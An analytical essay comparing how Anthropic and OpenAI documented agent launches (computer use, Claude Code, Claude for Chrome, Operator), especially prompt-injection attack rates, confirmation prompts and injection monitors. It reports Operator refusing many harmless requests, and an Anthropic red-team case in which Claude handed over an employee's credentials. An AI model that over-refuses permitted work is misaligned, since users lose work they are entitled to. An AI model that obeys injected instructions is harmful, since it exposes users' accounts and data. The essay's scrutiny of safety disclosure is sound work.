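In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers should also publish a system card when they add a major new capability. The launches came ten to twenty months earlier, so it would be unfair to fault them for not following this rule, but it is useful to ask which of them it would have changed.

Computer use would have qualified under the proposal, since Anthropic introduced it as "a groundbreaking new capability", and the addendum would have served as the required document. It is less clear whether Claude Code would have qualified, because programmers could already connect Claude to a terminal by writing their own software, and the launch mostly packaged that ability. The question makes no practical difference, because both releases came with a system card and the proposal doesn't require a card to describe the product.

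That leaves Chrome, where it is debatable whether acting in a user's logged-in accounts is a new capability or only new access. Suppose it counts. In the detailed version of its proposal, Anthropic would accept a system card "or equivalent documentation", with a summary of three things:

- the testing methods and results
- the model's capabilities, limitations and behavior
- how the deployment changes the risk assessment in earlier public documents

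The pilot post gives the results and some of the methods and describes the limitations frankly, but it lacks the last item. One paragraph might have supplied it, since much of the 2024 argument about computer use also applied to a browser. With that paragraph and a fuller account of the tests, Anthropic could have satisfied the rule in a blog post.

In its July 2025 proposal, Anthropic was just as flexible about format, asking for "system cards or other documentation". Anthropic's own standards therefore support complaints about missing contents much better than complaints about a missing system card.

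### Whether a model's document can cover a product

Documenting models makes good practical sense. Many products share one model, so a single card can report the model's knowledge of weapons or skill at hacking for all of them. Two of the three products also each launched on the same day as a new model and its document, so the public got a new safety assessment at launch.

This works fairly well for computer use, which was little more than the model and a loop of screenshots and clicks. Anthropic couldn't have tested everything developers would build around it. Claude Code also included software that Anthropic had built around the model, such as the permission rules, the default settings and the question about whether to trust a folder. The card came out at the same time but described almost none of this software. Researchers later found flaws in a part it left out, the way Claude Code read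 project settings.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* similarly argues that safety-relevant behavior comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model, and warns that documenting only the model may give regulators and buyers false assurance. With Claude Code, for example, a buyer who read only the perfect coding result in the February 2026 card would not have expected Claude to hand over an employee's credentials, as it did in Anthropic's red-team exercise that month.

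Claude Code began as a limited preview in which a person approved each change, which justifies publishing a shorter document but not omitting one. The approval prompts were the tool's main protection, yet Anthropic published no test of them until 2026. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, was also a limited research preview when it launched a month before Claude Code, and OpenAI published a system card for it the same day.

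### Launch posts and the people who read them

Few customers will read a system card. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 has 212 pages, according to VentureBeat. The attack rates in the Chrome post, 23.6% and 11.2%, spread much faster, and SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated them the next day. For a subscriber deciding whether to install the extension, an attack rate in a blog post is more useful than the same number deep in a long report.

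But the argument for launch posts works only if the posts describe the risks. The announcement of computer use left out prompt injection, and the post that introduced Claude Code didn't describe the tool's dangers. The argument is therefore a good defense of the Chrome pilot but a weak defense of the two earlier launches, because their posts reached the most readers and left out the most important warnings.

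Users also need to be able to act on a warning. VentureBeat quoted Willison, who thought it unfair for the Cowork advice to ask people who don't program to watch for signs of prompt injection. The Chrome advice to avoid medical and financial information was easier to follow, except in email, because it didn't require users to spot attacks.

### Figures that rivals did not publish

Anthropic did not publish an attack rate for computer use until four months after releasing it. Having only a small test need not have stopped Anthropic from publishing one sooner. In January 2025, OpenAI published a rate for Operator based on only 31 scenarios and described where they came from.

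The Chrome post compares better with what other companies published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of its 30 agents at the end of 2025. It also found no safety evaluation or outside testing for Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent already available during the Chrome pilot. Across the five browser agents in the index, 24 of 40 safety entries were blank.

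Anthropic was ahead of most of the market, but OpenAI had published attack rates for Operator seven months earlier. Doing better than companies that published nothing is also a low standard for a company that asks lawmakers to require disclosure.

Anthropic's lead was clearer in early 2026, when it began reporting its results by setting and number of attempts. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had reported more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers for GPT-5. Those figures measure effort, and a buyer can't use them to work out how likely an attack is to succeed. The gap had narrowed by August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI had added prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 card, with low failure rates for attacks typed directly into a chat and higher rates for those that came through tools and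 outside content.

### Whether anyone could check the Chrome figures

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the Chrome tests from the pilot post. A researcher would need the attacks, the model, the number of attempts and the rules for counting a success. By the summer after its November 2025 test, even Anthropic could not reproduce that test exactly, because the model that had graded the results was no longer available.

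Security is a fair reason to withhold the text of attacks that still work, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left out the model's name or the number of attempts. In its June 2026 proposal, Anthropic recommended that developers note the nature of anything they redact. A note like that in the pilot post would have let readers tell whether the omissions were a security decision or an oversight.

Giving readers enough detail to repeat the test may be too much to ask of a launch post. The same proposal includes a milder requirement, which Anthropic set for reports on catastrophic risk. A reader with only the public information should be able to reach an overall conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone who has seen everything.

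By that measure, the Chrome post does fairly well. Readers who learned that about one attack in nine succeeded could agree with Anthropic that the extension wasn't ready for general release. But Anthropic published no new rate when it expanded access to 10,000 users three weeks later, so readers had no updated figure for judging that decision. The computer use addendum does worse, because a model that is "better able" to recognize injections could fall for 5% of them or 60%. The launch documents for Claude Code gave no results for its permission system.

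### What outside assessors made of the record

Claude Code is the only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* with information in all eight safety fields. The index also names it as one of four agents with their own system cards, along with ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Claude Code doesn't have a dedicated card. For safety evaluations, the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry cites the card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model. The researchers' method was to record features of the agent and leave out those of the underlying model, so this looks like a mistake. Elsewhere, they counted only two agents with dedicated cards, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They used safer wording in *Further Details*, where they credited the same four agents only with disclosing "agentic safety evaluations".

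The researchers also based the perfect score on what was public on 31 December 2025, rather than on what Anthropic had published at launch. The entry's evidence for risks evaluated, internal results, outside testing and benchmark scores comes from the Opus 4.5 system card, published that November. The sandbox it lists dates from October 2025, and its one listed incident is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November. A field also counts as filled regardless of the quality of the information in it.

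The index doesn't cover Claude for Chrome, the launch for which Anthropic published the most product data. Staufer and colleagues, who compiled the 2025 edition, list Anthropic's chat assistant, Claude, as well as Claude Code, which they class as a chat application because people use it by typing in a terminal. The index excludes limited pre-releases, which would explain the extension's omission for most of 2025, but by the cutoff date it had been open to every paid plan for almost two weeks. Computer use has no entry either, and it probably wouldn't qualify, because the index requires that people can use an agent without software engineering skills.

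The Claude Code entry does support the case for a single product document. Its list of protections includes blocked websites and confirmations before purchases, which fit the browser extension much better than a terminal tool. It also repeats a claim that Anthropic later corrected, that Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it. Experts compiled these entries, and at least one other person reviewed each one. If they combined two products' safeguards, an ordinary customer reading the same scattered pages is unlikely to keep them apart.

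Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) had a similar difficulty with Anthropic's older documents. The center's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of its December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores the company's disclosure about Claude Opus 4. On two questions about training, the graders acknowledged that Anthropic had described its methods in earlier publications, but gave no credit because they couldn't tell whether those descriptions still applied. A customer who finds an old help page about the Chrome extension faces the same uncertainty.

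Anthropic received a point for only three of the first 36 indicators, which cover training data, computing resources and model design. It earned them for describing how it acquires data, how its web crawler works and how it notifies users that it may train on their data. It told the graders that most of the rest was proprietary.

Those scores measure almost nothing about the safety of the three products. A browser user's safety doesn't depend on how much water a data center consumed or how many people worked on the model. One figure Anthropic doesn't disclose is the amount of computation used to train Opus 4. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested using training computation to decide which developers a law should cover, so an outsider has to estimate whether the model would exceed the threshold.

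### OpenAI's separate card for Operator

OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, published on 23 January 2025, covers an agent that uses a web browser through screenshots, much as Claude does. OpenAI organized it around three sources of harm: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, and a website that attacks the agent.

Anthropic's launch documents have no counterpart to the part on mistakes. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 ordinary requests, such as shopping and managing email. It made 13 harmful errors, five of which were hard to undo or possibly severe. The errors included emailing the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. At that rate, someone who gave the agent ten tasks a day would see one of the worse errors every two days on average.

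OpenAI estimated that asking for confirmation cut this risk by about 90%, which would lengthen the interval to about 20 days. It also tested Operator on 607 tasks that included a risky action, and the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. Anthropic relied on confirmations in the Chrome pilot but published no such rate. Neither company measured whether people would read the requests before clicking.

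The card is also more informative about the cost of the defenses. A separate program paused Operator when it suspected a prompt injection, and it caught 76 of 77 attacks in testing. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%. If false alarms were independent, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one:

1 − (1 − 46/13,704)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.15

The real figure is probably lower because similar screens tend to cause alarms together. OpenAI also disclosed that Operator often refused harmless requests. On a standard test, it accepted only 55% of them, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

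For catastrophic risks, OpenAI directly tested Operator's ability to use a browser, whereas Anthropic had mostly relied on earlier tests to reason about computer use. OpenAI adapted two evaluations, one on using biological tools and one on acquiring money and computing power. Operator succeeded in 1% of the biology tasks. It reached a DNA supplier's upload page in all ten attempts but struggled to read long sequences from the screen. OpenAI's results, which readers can examine, support Anthropic's view that a screen was a clumsy way to work.

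OpenAI's results also have gaps. Operator's overall score on the biology tasks was 1%, but it passed 12 of 30 attempts at the three tasks OpenAI called representative. If all tasks counted equally, a 1% score would require more than 80 tasks, with failures on nearly all the others. OpenAI didn't explain how the results on the three tasks fit with the overall score.

OpenAI's prompt injection test for Operator is no easier to check than Anthropic's. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time without mitigations, 47% with better instructions and 23% against the final version. No whole number of successes out of 31 scenarios gives 62% or 47%, so OpenAI must have repeated the scenarios or averaged the results in a way it didn't describe. It also chose scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of the model, so its 23% can't be meaningfully compared with the 11.2% for Chrome. OpenAI did assess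 the attacks that still worked, which Anthropic didn't do in the Chrome post. After a manual review, it judged only one to be truly concerning and reported that the monitor caught it.

So OpenAI's card for Operator disclosed more about how a product behaves than any of Anthropic's launch documents did. Most of the additional information came from measuring more things, and OpenAI could have published the same results in a blog post. The card also doesn't prove that OpenAI documented products as a matter of principle, because Operator introduced a new model as well. OpenAI had signed the same White House commitments as Anthropic, and these arguably required a report on that model anyway.

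A better test of the format came in March 2025, when OpenAI let selected developers build on the same model, a change in access like the Chrome pilot. OpenAI added a dated section to the card explaining what had become riskier. For example, developers could rewrite the standing instructions, and an attack could do more damage outside a browser. But OpenAI described its new red-teaming only in words, with no attack rate for the new setting. The permanent card gave OpenAI an obvious place for the update but didn't ensure that the update included measurements.

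The single document was also sufficient for only four months. In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's model with one based on o3 and described the change in an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card. The developer version kept the old model. Operator's users then needed the addendum, the o3 and o4-mini card and the original Operator card, while developers still needed the original card with its March section.
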